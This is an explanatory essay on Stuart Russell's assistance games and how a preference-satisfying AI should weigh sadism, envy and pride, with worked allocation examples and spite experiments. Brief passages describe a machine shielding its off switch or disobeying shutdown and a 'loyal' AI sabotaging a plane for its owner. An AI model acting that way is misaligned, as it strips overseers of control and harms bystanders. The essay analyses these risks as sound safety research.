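# Negative altruism, envy and pride in assistance games for beneficial AI

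## Assistance games and the people they serve

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. The machine starts with a rough guess, improves it by watching what the person does, and acts on it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, that developers should build advanced AI this way.

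The proposal runs into an old problem in moral philosophy, because some people want others to be worse off. A sadist enjoys someone else's pain, and an envious man would feel better if his neighbour's house were smaller. We can call such wishes hostile preferences. Whoever designs a machine whose only job is to satisfy preferences has to choose how it treats the hostile ones.

### Three principles

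Russell begins with a complaint about how his field normally works. In what he calls the standard model, engineers write down an objective and build a machine that pursues it. This is fine while the machine is weak, because if the objective turns out to be wrong they can switch the thing off and try again. A very capable machine with a wrong objective would pursue it anyway, and it would have a reason to keep its off switch out of reach, since almost no goal is easier to achieve when you are dead. Russell wants to replace the standard model with three principles:

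1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

Stuart Russell uses "preferences" very broadly. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a life you might go on to lead, the life you would pick is the one you prefer. Preferences in this sense cover everything a person might care about, including what happens to other people.

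The machine learns these preferences without adopting them. A robot in a vegetarian household learns that the family doesn't eat meat and stops cooking it for them, but can still cook it for the neighbours. Russell also doesn't want engineers to install a list of approved values, and writes that AI researchers have no business deciding what people ought to want.

### How the game works

The game has two players, a person and a machine, and both receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on a quantity θ that describes the person's preferences. The person knows θ, while the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

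Each round, the person acts and the machine updates its distribution over θ by Bayes' rule. A candidate value of θ gains probability if someone with those preferences would have been likely to act that way, and loses it otherwise. The machine then picks the action with the highest expected payoff under the new distribution, which may be to ask the person a question.

Russell's 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, illustrate the mechanism with a small numerical example. The human, whom Russell calls Harriet in the book, wants paperclips and staples. She values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, so θ, the value of a paperclip in dollars, is 0.49. The machine's only information is that the two values add up to a dollar, and it treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The machine then makes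 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

| Harriet makes | Worth to her | Machine then makes | Total worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $46.92 |
| 1 of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $45.08 |

If Harriet were alone, she would make two staples. But if she did that with the machine watching, it would infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 more. She barely cares which item she gets, and would much rather have a hundred mixed items. By making one of each, she loses two cents on her own work but gains $4.10 on the machine's.

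This only works if the machine interprets her choice as she intends it. *Human Compatible* gives a pair of strategies that meets this condition. Two staples followed by 90 more give Harriet 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ) dollars. One of each followed by 50 of each is worth $51 whatever θ is. The two are equal when θ is about 0.446. So she should make two staples if she values a paperclip below 44.6 cents, two paperclips if she values one above 55.4 cents, and one of each in between.

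When the machine sees one of each, it estimates that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, with an average of 0.5. On that estimate, 50 of each is worth $50 and 90 of either is worth $45. When it sees two staples, its average for θ drops to about 0.22, and 90 staples are worth roughly $70. The two players' strategies are in equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by switching while the other doesn't.

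The machine never learns that the true figure is 49 cents, but it learns enough to choose well. Russell writes that it acts just as it would with exact knowledge. This is very nearly right, except that for values in two narrow ranges, around 44.5 and 55.5 cents, the machine chooses differently than it would with full information, which costs Harriet up to eleven cents.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, also infers preferences from behaviour, but it would miss Harriet's message because it assumes the person behaves as though nobody were watching. If Harriet were alone and her θ were 0.49, she would never make one of each.

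### Waiting for permission

The same uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer to Harriet. Suppose it could book her an expensive hotel, and it believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once has an expected value of +10, and dropping the plan has a value of 0. The machine can also explain the plan and let Harriet veto it. There is a 40 percent chance that she would say no, for a value of 0, and a 60 percent chance that she would say yes, for an average value of +30. Asking first therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = +18, which is higher than that of booking at once.

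In that calculation, Harriet never makes a mistake. If she picks the wrong answer at random a fraction *e* of the time, the value of waiting falls to 18 − 26*e*, and the machine does better to act without her once *e* passes about 0.31. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, studied this case of a person who reasons imperfectly. They proved that the machine will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants, rather than relying on a single best guess, however good.

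Wrong starting beliefs are a worse problem. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the book and several related papers in the *Alignment Newsletter*, describes Ryan Carey's result that a machine with mistaken beliefs about the payoff may no longer obey an instruction to shut down. Russell answers that the machine should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. Shah thinks that could work in principle but doubts that anyone can compute it. The advice also matters for hostile preferences, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. A machine that begins by ruling out spite will explain every spiteful act in some other way.

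### What researchers have built

For years researchers could solve only toy versions of these games, with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant that helps a player build a house in Minecraft, a block-building video game, without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Laidlaw and colleagues left language models for future work, which others had taken up by September 2026. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a language-model assistant that asks a question only when the answer should improve the result enough to justify the bother of asking. On household planning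 tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for a person and an assistant who learn together over many rounds. In the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a class of games that a machine can solve exactly and quickly, and tested the approach on stacking blocks. In their example,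 a robot using the older technique assumes the person acts as though alone. If it starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it will build that shape whatever the person does.

All of these systems and proofs concern one person at a time. Players in the Minecraft assistance game want a house, and the game cannot represent a desire for someone else's house to fall down.

### From one person to many

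The simplest way to design machines for a world of many people is to have each one serve its owner and ignore everyone else. Russell calls this loyal AI and thinks it would go badly. In his example, Harriet has double-booked her wedding anniversary with a meeting with the secretary-general, and her machine solves the problem by arranging a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane. He argues that laws would be of limited help, because a clever machine working for an unscrupulous owner will look for ways to harm others that are legal or that nobody can detect. Shah is less pessimistic. He suggests that if everyone has such a machine, the ordinary ways in which people punish each other for bad behaviour may remain effective.

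Russell's alternative is for the machine to take everyone into account. To do that, it uses each person's utility, a number that measures how strongly he or she favours an outcome. A utilitarian picks the action that produces the greatest total good across everyone it affects. Some utilitarians take the good to be pleasure. Preference utilitarians take it to be whatever each person prefers, and don't let philosophers or engineers overrule those preferences. Russell takes this view from the economist John Harsanyi. With *n* people, the machine maximises the sum of their utilities, U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ.

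Harsanyi also published a theorem in 1955 that seems to support adding utilities. Suppose that each person, and the planner who decides for them, chooses under risk as standard expected-utility theory requires, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. In Mongin's (1994) version of the theorem, the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant: u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b.

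How much this proves is disputed. The theorem does not determine the weights, and Harsanyi needed a further argument, about what an impersonal planner would do, to make them equal. The theorem also requires everyone to hold the same beliefs about how the world will turn out. Russell reports, from joint work with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai, that when beliefs differ, the weights have to shift over time towards the people whose predictions come true. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), the economist Amartya Sen thought Harsanyi's results hardly relevant to social ethics, though Mongin had earlier argued that at least one of Sen's main objections can be answered.

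The theorem constrains how a planner combines people's utilities but puts no limit on what those utilities contain, so it does not exclude hostile preferences. Someone who would pay to see his neighbour suffer can have consistent preferences, and his utility then goes into the sum like anyone else's.

Adding up people's utilities requires putting them on one scale, and behaviour alone doesn't determine that scale. Alice will trade one lollipop to avoid one pinprick whether she values them at +1 and −1 or at +1000 and −1000. Russell suspects that people's scales don't differ by very large factors and that machines could estimate them, perhaps with help from neuroscience. A household robot that gave everyone equal weight would also be hard to sell, because it would leave its owner without dinner to help people in Somalia. Russell therefore accepts that the robot will need to favour its owner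 somewhat.

People may also have a reason to mislead a machine that watches several of them act and then maximises the sum of their payoffs, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) warned in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Similarly, results from voting theory show that with three or more possible outcomes, any procedure that isn't a dictatorship will sometimes reward strategic behaviour. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found that one kind of game avoids this problem if people have to earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own work. They would then give up too much reward by faking a preference, so their work shows what they want.

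### "Nasty" humans

Russell saw early on that the people in his model might be unpleasant. His 2017 slides, also titled *Provably Beneficial AI*, have a first version of the three principles, with "values" where he later wrote "preferences". Near the end, under the heading "Reasons for working hard", he lists what is wrong with humans, starting with "nasty". They are also irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, short of computing power and different from one another.

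Most items on that list make preferences hard to discover. A weak-willed person still has preferences, and a machine with a good enough model of weakness of will could find them and help. Nastiness is a different problem, because even if the machine understood a sadist perfectly, the designer would still not know what it should do for him.

Sometimes the problem goes away when the machine understands the person better. Russell describes an official who takes bribes because his salary won't cover his children's schooling. A machine that watches him should conclude that he badly wants his children to do well, and it can look for a way to help that hurts nobody. But this works because the official harms others only as a means to something else. Russell concedes that machines may need to treat people differently if they actively want others to suffer.

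By 2019 he described such people as having negative altruism, by which he means getting happiness purely from other people being worse off, even when nothing in one's own life improves. On the 2019 slides, under "Nasty", he proposes to "zero out" these preferences, which amounts to giving them no weight when the machine adds up what people want. In brackets he lists the ones he means, sadism and "pride/envy". Envy here is unhappiness that someone else is better off than oneself. Pride here is happiness at being better off than someone else, not satisfaction in a job well done.

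*Human Compatible*, from the same year, is more careful. Russell agrees with Harsanyi, who left antisocial preferences out of his sum, about sadism and malice, and says designers may reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales". He considers treating pride and envy the same way but has doubts. A machine may have trouble distinguishing a person who cares a lot about her neighbour but also envies him from one who cares only a little. Pride and envy are also so widespread that ignoring them could have large effects, and Russell thinks they may be essential to self-esteem.

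The book is the better guide to Russell's view, since a bullet point on a slide is too short to include his doubts. Those doubts matter because, by his account, negative altruism comes much more from envy, resentment and pride than from sadism and malice. He connects envy, resentment and pride with positional goods, which people value partly because others have less of them or a worse version. His examples include cars, houses, education and income. A designer who followed the slide exactly would tell the machine to disregard part of the reason people want many ordinary things.

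In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell restates the three principles and lists the preferences of "evil individuals" and positional goods among the open research problems.

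## How malice, envy and pride enter the machine's calculation

In *Human Compatible*, Russell works through the smallest case in which these preferences matter, where two people, Alice and Bob, share a machine called Robbie. He divides what each person wants into two parts. The first is intrinsic well-being, written w, which covers things like food, warmth and safety that are good for a person regardless of how others are doing. The second is how much each cares about the other's well-being. Russell acknowledges considerable dispute about whether preferences divide this neatly, but sets it aside.

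His notes give the utilities as

UA = wA + CAB wB

UB = wB + CBA wA

CAB is Alice's caring coefficient towards Bob, and CBA is Bob's towards Alice. If CAB is positive, Alice is nice and will give up some of her well-being to improve Bob's. If it is zero, she is selfish and would take everything Bob has if she could get away with it, but only because she wants it for herself. If it is negative, she is nasty, which Russell calls negative altruism. With a coefficient of −0.5, she would accept losing one unit of well-being if that made Bob lose more than two.

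Economists have long used formulas like this, an idea that *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017) traces to the 1880s. The early version gave each person's payoff a weight between 0 and 1, so it could not represent malice. Powers and colleagues also allow negative weights, even on one's own payoff. Russell's formulas rule that out by fixing the weight on one's own payoff at 1.

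### Adding the two utilities

Robbie maximises the sum of the two utilities. Russell doesn't write the sum out, but it follows directly from his formulas:

UA + UB = (1 + CBA) wA + (1 + CAB) wB

Bob's well-being has a total weight of 1 + CAB, which we can call his effective weight. The 1 comes from Bob's own desire to do well, and CAB comes from Alice's feelings about his well-being. Bob's feelings about Alice count toward her effective weight instead.

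Russell gives no numbers, so suppose Robbie has 12 units of food to divide and a person's well-being is the natural logarithm of the number of units they receive. Each extra unit then adds less well-being than the one before. Robbie gets the highest total by dividing the food in proportion to the effective weights.

| Alice towards Bob | Bob towards Alice | Effective weights (Alice, Bob) | Alice gets | Bob gets |
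|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5, 1 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1, 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 9 | 3 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 6 | 6 |

When Alice is malicious and Bob is indifferent to her, Robbie gives her 8 units of food and him 4. Compared with an even split, the food raises Alice's well-being by 0.29 and lowers Bob's by 0.41, so it would not justify the change by itself. But Alice also gets 0.20 from knowing that Bob has less. Robbie counts that pleasure like any other, which brings her total gain to 0.49, more than Bob's loss.

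If Bob cares about Alice, he does even worse, because his concern for her raises her effective weight to 1.5. He ends up with 3 units, while Alice, who wishes him ill, gets 9.

Russell discusses the milder case in which Bob is kind and Alice is merely selfish. He expects readers to find it unfair that Bob gets less just because he is nicer. He answers that if Bob resented this, the model would need a term for his resentment. Without that term, he writes, Bob would be content with the outcome and would even resist a transfer from Alice to himself, because it would make him less happy overall.

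That last claim is wrong for the split that Robbie chooses. With a caring coefficient of 0.5, Bob would be happiest with 8 units for himself and 4 for Alice. Robbie gives him 4.8, so Bob would want more. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) analyses almost the same problem, with one good and logarithmic utility. It shows that a person wants to give some of the good away only if his coefficient exceeds the other person's share divided by his own share. Here that ratio is 1.5, three times Bob's coefficient.

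The claim would still fail if Bob cared more about Alice. When Robbie has maximised total utility, any small transfer that lowers one person's utility must raise the other's by the same amount. A selfish Alice always loses by giving up food, so Bob must gain by receiving it. Russell suggests imagining that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. If Bob cares about her twice as much as about himself, Robbie leaves him 3 units, but he would still rather have 4. Kindness therefore makes Bob lose something he would have liked to keep, so the complaint about unfairness still holds.

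If Alice's coefficient is above −1, Bob's effective weight is positive, and Robbie never destroys Bob's food just to please her. At −1 Bob's weight is zero, and below that Robbie would destroy the food even if nobody else could use it. Few people hate anyone that much, but negative coefficients from many people add up, so a large hostile group could bring Bob's weight down to zero with much weaker feelings.

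If Alice and Bob both have coefficients of −1, their utilities always sum to zero, and Robbie has no reason to prefer one split to another. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the same result for larger groups of AI agents whose altruism levels are all −1. In that model, an agent has the same altruism level towards everyone, whereas Russell's coefficients apply to pairs of people, so Alice's can be positive towards Bob and negative towards his brother.

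Moderate mutual malice reduces Alice and Bob's share when someone else also needs food. If both coefficients are −0.5, they still get 6 units each when the food is only for them, but their effective weights add up to 1 instead of 2. Suppose a third person, Carol, needs food too, and neither likes nor dislikes them, and they feel the same about her. If Alice and Bob were indifferent to each other, each of the three would get 4 units. Because of their malice, Carol gets 6 and they get 3 each.

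### Why Alice cares about Bob's well-being and not his utility

In Russell's formulas, Alice cares about Bob's intrinsic well-being, wB. She could instead care about his overall utility, UB, which also includes his feelings about other people. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, prefer the second version because it covers everything that matters to the other person. For example, when two friends go out to dinner, each may enjoy both the other's pleasure in the meal and the other's pleasure in being with a happy friend.

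Alice's utility then depends on Bob's, which depends on Alice's, and so on without end. Russell mentions this difficulty in a note, where he cites the economist Hajime Hori and says that stable solutions sometimes exist but that one can question the underlying model.

For two people the algebra is short. Replace wB with UB in Alice's formula and wA with UA in Bob's, and solve the pair of equations:

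UA = (wA + CAB wB) / (1 − CAB CBA)

Bob's utility has the same form. If the two coefficients multiply to exactly 1, the formula breaks down. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) gives the example of two people who must each be one unit happier than the other, which is impossible. It also describes a pair whose utilities are each the square root of the other's. Both people could be at 0 or both at 1, and the model provides no way to choose between these outcomes.

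When the product is greater than 1, a solution exists but makes no sense. Ray and Vohra give the example of two people who each care about the other's utility twice as much as their own direct enjoyment. According to the solution, both become happier if either loses something. The economist David Pearce, whom Ray and Vohra quote, explains that if the first person loses one unit, the second person's utility falls by two, which lowers the first person's by another four, and so on without end.

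Strong mutual hatred produces the same kind of nonsensical result. If both coefficients are −2, Alice's utility is (2wB − wA)/3, so she would want the person she hates to prosper and herself to suffer.

Heifetz and colleagues exclude these cases by requiring the product of the coefficients to be less than 1. This limits how strongly two people can feel if they love each other or hate each other, but not if one loves and the other hates. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when a system of this kind gives each person a single utility for every way of dividing the goods. Simon and colleagues found that the regress can usually be resolved, but only for altruists, and their definition of an altruist excludes anyone who is better off when another person suffers.

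The circular version doesn't change how Robbie divides the 12 units, because when he adds the two utilities, both effective weights are divided by the same number, 1 − CAB CBA. It does change how much the pair counts relative to everyone else. If Alice and Bob each have a coefficient of 0.5, their effective weights are each 2 instead of 1.5. This double counting worried the decision theorists David Bell and Ralph Keeney, who, as Simon and colleagues report, advised including only the value that people place on their own outcomes.

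Russell's choice to count only well-being also stops malice from spreading through friendships. Suppose Alice is fond of Bob, with a coefficient of 0.5, Bob hates Carol, with a coefficient of −0.5, and nobody has any other feelings. On Russell's formulas, Carol's effective weight is 0.5, and she gets 2 of the 12 units. If Alice instead cares about Bob's whole utility, including the satisfaction of his hatred, Carol's weight drops to 0.25 and she gets about 1.1 units, although Alice has nothing against her. Heifetz and colleagues describe a similar chain in which a person acquires a stake in the welfare of someone she may never have heard of.

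### Envy and pride

Malice doesn't depend on how Alice is doing herself, whereas envy and pride do. Russell therefore adds two terms that depend on the difference between the two people's well-being. EAB is the strength of Alice's envy of Bob, and PAB is the strength of her pride:

UA = wA + CAB wB − EAB (wB − wA) + PAB (wA − wB)

Collecting the terms gives

UA = (1 + EAB + PAB) wA + (CAB − EAB − PAB) wB

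Envy and pride both reduce the coefficient on Bob's well-being, just as malice does. Russell therefore concludes that they act on Bob's well-being exactly like sadism. All else being equal, a proud or envious Alice is happier when Bob is worse off.

The conclusion is right about that number, but envy and pride also increase the number in front of Alice's own well-being, which malice leaves alone. The difference shows when Robbie adds the two utilities. Let KA stand for Alice's envy and pride together, EAB + PAB, and KB for Bob's. Then

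UA + UB = (1 + CBA + KA − KB) wA + (1 + CAB + KB − KA) wB

If Alice and Bob are equally envious, KA and KB cancel, and Robbie divides the food 6 to 6, as he would if neither compared themselves with the other. The terms also cancel if Alice is proud and Bob is envious to the same degree, which is probably common when one person is better off than the other.

When only one person is envious, Robbie favours that person. Suppose Bob has an envy coefficient of 0.3 and Alice has no feelings about him. Her effective weight is 0.7 and his is 1.3, so he gets 7.8 units and she gets 4.2. Malice of the same strength would have given him only about 7.1.

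The two effective weights add up to 2 + CAB + CBA. Malice lowers this total, while envy and pride only move weight from one person to the other. Carol would therefore gain nothing if her neighbours envied each other equally, and all three would still get 4 units.

### What happens on a different scale

These differences between envy and malice depend on the scale of each person's utility. Bob's envy makes his utility 1.3wB − 0.3wA, which puts more weight on his own well-being than Alice's utility puts on hers. A designer might object that Bob shouldn't count for more just because he is envious, and divide his utility by 1.3 so that his own well-being has a weight of 1.

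Rescaling Bob's utility doesn't change any of his choices, but his utility becomes wB − 0.23wA, the same as that of a person with no envy and a malice coefficient of −0.23. Robbie now gives Bob about 6.8 units and gives Alice about 5.2. Bob loses more than half of what he had gained from his envy, though he still does better than he would without it.

Rescaling also changes the result for people who envy each other equally. If Alice and Bob both have envy coefficients of 0.3 and the designer rescales both utilities, they still receive equal shares, but each has an effective weight of only 0.77. If Carol joins them, she gets 4.7 units and they get 3.6 each, so their mutual envy now affects the allocation much as mutual malice would.

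The reverse argument has a more alarming result. A malicious Alice with a coefficient of −0.5 has the utility wA − 0.5wB. Doubling it gives 2wA − wB, the utility of an Alice with no malice whose envy and pride coefficients add up to 1. The two Alices would make the same decision in every situation, but if Bob is indifferent to her, Robbie gives the malicious Alice 8 units and Bob 4, while the envious Alice gets all 12.

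As with the lollipops and pinpricks, we can't tell from behaviour which scale is right, and here a factor of two determines whether Bob eats. Giving everyone's own well-being a weight of 1 at least prevents people from getting a larger share just because the formula describes them as envious rather than malicious.

### Being ahead and being behind

Russell calls his formula for envy and pride somewhat oversimplified, and one simplification greatly affects the results above. He defines envy as unhappiness at being behind, but the envy term in the formula also applies when the envious person is ahead. It then becomes positive and adds to his happiness, which is pride by Russell's own definitions. When Bob has 7.8 units to Alice's 4.2, he has nothing left to envy, so Robbie is satisfying pride, which Bob was assumed not to have.

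The remedy is to count envy only when a person is behind and pride only when ahead. With coefficients of 0.3 again and no other feelings, Robbie would then divide the 12 units as follows.

| Who feels what | Russell's formula (Alice–Bob) | Envy only when behind, pride only when ahead (Alice–Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is envious | 4.2–7.8 | 6–6 |
| Bob is proud | 4.2–7.8 | 4.2–7.8 |
| Both are envious | 6–6 | 6–6 |
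| Both are proud | 6–6 | 7.8–4.2 or 4.2–7.8 |

Envy now leaves the even split unchanged, because it gives Robbie a reason to help Bob catch up with Alice but no reason to push him past her. If Bob is proud, he still gets the larger share. If both people are proud, their pride no longer cancels out, because the one who is ahead gains pleasure while the other loses only food. Robbie therefore gets a higher total by making them unequal, and the total is the same whichever of them has more.

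Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, measured such feelings with separate terms for being ahead and being behind. Participants repeatedly chose between two ways of paying themselves and another player, with payoffs drawn at random from 1 to 5. They compared 526 possible utility functions to see which described the choices best. In the function they selected, most people gave a stranger's payoff positive weight, but only about a ninth of the weight they gave their own. That corresponds to a caring coefficient of roughly 0.1, much weaker than the kindness in the examples above.

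Participants disliked being ahead more than they disliked being behind, which is the opposite of pride, but they predicted that other people would dislike being behind more. Stanley and colleagues also found that antisocial preferences were more common than previously estimated. The experiment involved small payments between strangers, so the results may not apply to how people feel about a neighbour's nicer house. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that a single number, as used in Russell's formula, can describe how people feel about both being ahead and being behind.

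In Russell's formula, a gap twice as large causes twice as much envy. Evidence from Stanley and colleagues casts doubt on this. They found that people's sensitivity to inequality grew faster than the inequality itself, so a formula fitted to small gaps would underestimate the reaction to large ones. Russell accepts that more general models are possible. He notes that some people would give up part of the total to avoid severe inequality, and that others would prefer that nobody had preferences about inequality at all.

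He also points out that people usually compare what they can see, such as status and possessions, rather than well-being itself. Suppose Bob works evenings and weekends to buy a better car but ends up no better off than Alice overall. The formula shows no difference between them and therefore no envy. But Alice sees only the car, and may start working weekends too.

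## Telling malice and envy from other motives

A machine has to recognise a hostile preference before it can treat it specially, and envy is hard to recognise in someone who is also kind. Russell worried that a caring but envious Alice would look much like a mildly caring one.

His formula for envy and pride shows how close the resemblance is. Suppose Alice has a caring coefficient of 0.5, and her envy and pride add up to 0.3. Her utility is then 1.3wA + 0.2wB, so she will give up one unit of her own well-being only if Bob gains more than 6.5. A second Alice with no envy or pride and a caring coefficient of 0.154 has utility wA + 0.154wB, which gives the same threshold. The two Alices always make the same choices, so Robbie could not tell them apart by watching them, however long he watched.

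All that Robbie can learn from such choices is the ratio of the weight on Bob's well-being to the weight on Alice's own. Leaving out the subscripts, this is

r = (C − E − P) / (1 + E + P)

and very different people can have the same ratio:

| Caring (C) | Envy and pride together (E + P) | Ratio (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.154 | 0 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.154 |
| 1.31 | 1 | 0.154 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
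| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

The lower half of the table is more worrying. An Alice with a ratio of −0.5 will accept a loss to hurt Bob. She may be malicious, or she may care about him as much as the kind Alice above but be very envious, and her behaviour is the same in both cases. Suppose a designer tells Robbie to ignore envy and pride but count everything else, and Bob has no feelings about Alice. When Robbie divides the 12 units of food from the earlier examples, Bob should get 4 units if Alice is malicious and 7.2 if she is kind but envious.

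### Two ratios and three unknowns

Economists have a better-known model that treats being ahead and being behind separately. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted a single explanation for why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but will pay to punish free riders. They proposed that some people dislike inequality. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, write the utility of person i, who is paired with person j, as

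Ui = xi − α max(xj − xi, 0) − β max(xi − xj, 0)

Here x is the money each person ends up with, α measures how much i minds having less than others, and β measures how much i minds having more. The α term is zero when i doesn't have less, and the β term when i doesn't have more. Envy is a positive α, and pride in Russell's sense would be a negative β.

We can combine this with Russell's model by keeping his caring coefficient and counting envy only when Alice is behind and pride only when she is ahead. Robbie can then watch her in both positions and learn two ratios:

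behind: (C − E) / (1 + E)

ahead: (C − P) / (1 + P)

That is an improvement, but two ratios can't determine three unknowns. Suppose Robbie finds a ratio of 0.154 when Alice is behind and 0.5 when she is ahead. She may have a caring coefficient of 0.5, envy (E) of 0.3 and no pride (P), or a caring coefficient of 0.8, envy of 0.56 and pride of 0.2. Or she may care only a little, at 0.154, feel no envy, and dislike being ahead of Bob (a P of −0.23). Robbie can be sure only that (1 + E)/(1 + P) is 1.3, so E is greater than P.

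Fehr and Schmidt's own formula avoids the problem because it has no caring coefficient, so two ratios are enough to determine α and β. For this Alice, though, α comes out at −0.13, which would mean she enjoys being behind. The formula would predict all her choices correctly but imply the wrong motive for them.

### Choices without a comparison

To do better, Robbie needs choices that envy and pride don't affect. Russell remarks that people usually compare what they can see, such as cars and houses, so Robbie could look at choices about things that are harder to see. If Alice would make sacrifices to relieve Bob's back pain but not to help him get a better car, she probably cares about him but minds his having the car. Suppose her ratio is 0.5 for things that nobody compares and 0.154 for things that everybody can see. Robbie can then take 0.5 as her caring coefficient and calculate that her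 envy and pride coefficients add up to 0.3. This assumes that, envy aside, she cares equally about Bob's back and his car, which may not be true.

Robbie might also be able to estimate Alice's envy from how her choices change as the gap between her and Bob widens. If sensitivity to inequality grows faster than the inequality itself, as Stanley and colleagues found, envy will hardly affect her choices when the two are nearly level, and those choices will mostly reflect how much she cares about Bob.

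Both methods assume that Alice has stable feelings that Robbie can infer. An experiment reported in *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences* gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Participants could pay to reduce another person's payoff, and they did so more often when they were ahead than when they were behind. When the experimenters presented equivalent tasks as creating money instead of destroying it, the pattern reversed. A machine that had seen only one version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

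### Greed, anger and revenge

Of the several other motives that can make Alice harm Bob, greed is the easiest to separate from malice. Robbie can test for it by finding a way for Alice to gain as much without harming anyone. If she is only greedy, she will then lose interest in Bob's share.

Anger is harder to tell from malice. In Russell's example, a frustrated Harriet slaps a ten-year-old and may regret it at once. He thinks a machine that saw this should usually attribute the slap to anger and a lack of self-control rather than sadism. The regret is useful evidence, because a sadist would have got what she wanted. But Robbie needs to know how anger starts and fades, and Russell notes that machines are at a disadvantage because they can't simulate an emotion in themselves to see what it leads to.

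Anger can even come from kindness. Harriet is furious when the child refuses to do her homework, because she wants the child to have a better life than she had. If Robbie counted each outburst as slight evidence of malice, it would infer that Harriet's caring coefficient is negative when it is positive.

*The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews many experiments in which people can destroy each other's money. Passing conditions greatly affected how destructive people were. Extreme heat made them more destructive. Giving them something else to do made them less so, which suggests that some were just bored. In one experiment, 22 percent of participants destroyed money in the ordinary version and none did after a hug. A wish to harm that a hug can remove is hard to see as a preference about how one's life should go, which is the kind of preference Russell wants machines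 to satisfy.

Anger doesn't have a consistent effect either. Jeon and Mago describe a study by Zeitzoff in two Israeli cities, in which participants could pay to destroy the income of a partner who had punished them. Making participants angry increased the destruction in the city less exposed to rocket fire and reduced it in the city more exposed.

Russell does class revenge as a form of malice. In a note to *Human Compatible*, he accepts that it helps to keep members of a community in line, but argues that a policy of deterrence and prevention would work equally well. Under such a policy, the harm to the wrongdoer is a drawback to be weighed against the benefit to everyone else, whereas for an avenger that harm is the goal.

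The two motives lead to the same act, so a machine has to look at what would change the person's mind. Someone who punishes to protect others should lose interest if the wrongdoer can't repeat the offense and nobody else would hear of the punishment. She should also respond to excuses. Jeon and Mago report an experiment in Japan during the pandemic, in which people gave up money to reduce donations to shops that had stayed open against the government's request. When they learned that a shop was taking safety precautions or was close to bankruptcy, they punished it no more than other shops.

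### Paying to make other people poorer

The simplest way to rule out greed in an experiment is to let people destroy someone else's money without keeping any of it. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, did this with 116 people in groups of four. The players first won money by betting. Two in each group, chosen by the alphabetical order of their surnames, got larger stakes and a gift. Everyone could then see what the others had and pay between 2 and 25 pence for each pound of it they destroyed.

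In the main sessions, 62.5 percent of players paid to burn other people's money, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of her earnings. Raising the price made little difference until it reached 25 pence. Some players may have misunderstood the game, but even among those who seemed to understand the instructions and had heard an extra explanation, 58 percent burned money.

The amount of money burned doesn't measure malice, because players may have had other motives. Most players burned at least as much of the richest person's money as of the next richest person's, which suggests envy or a dislike of inequality. Players who had received no gift also cared whether the others had won their money or been given it, which looks more like a sense of justice. Players who had received gifts expected the others to burn their money, and may have been retaliating in advance.

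A later version of the experiment, in Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye*, carried out only one randomly chosen player's decisions, which removed most of the reason to retaliate. Almost half the players still burned other players' money, and they eliminated about 23 percent of the others' earnings. About three in four seemed to want to reduce differences in rank.

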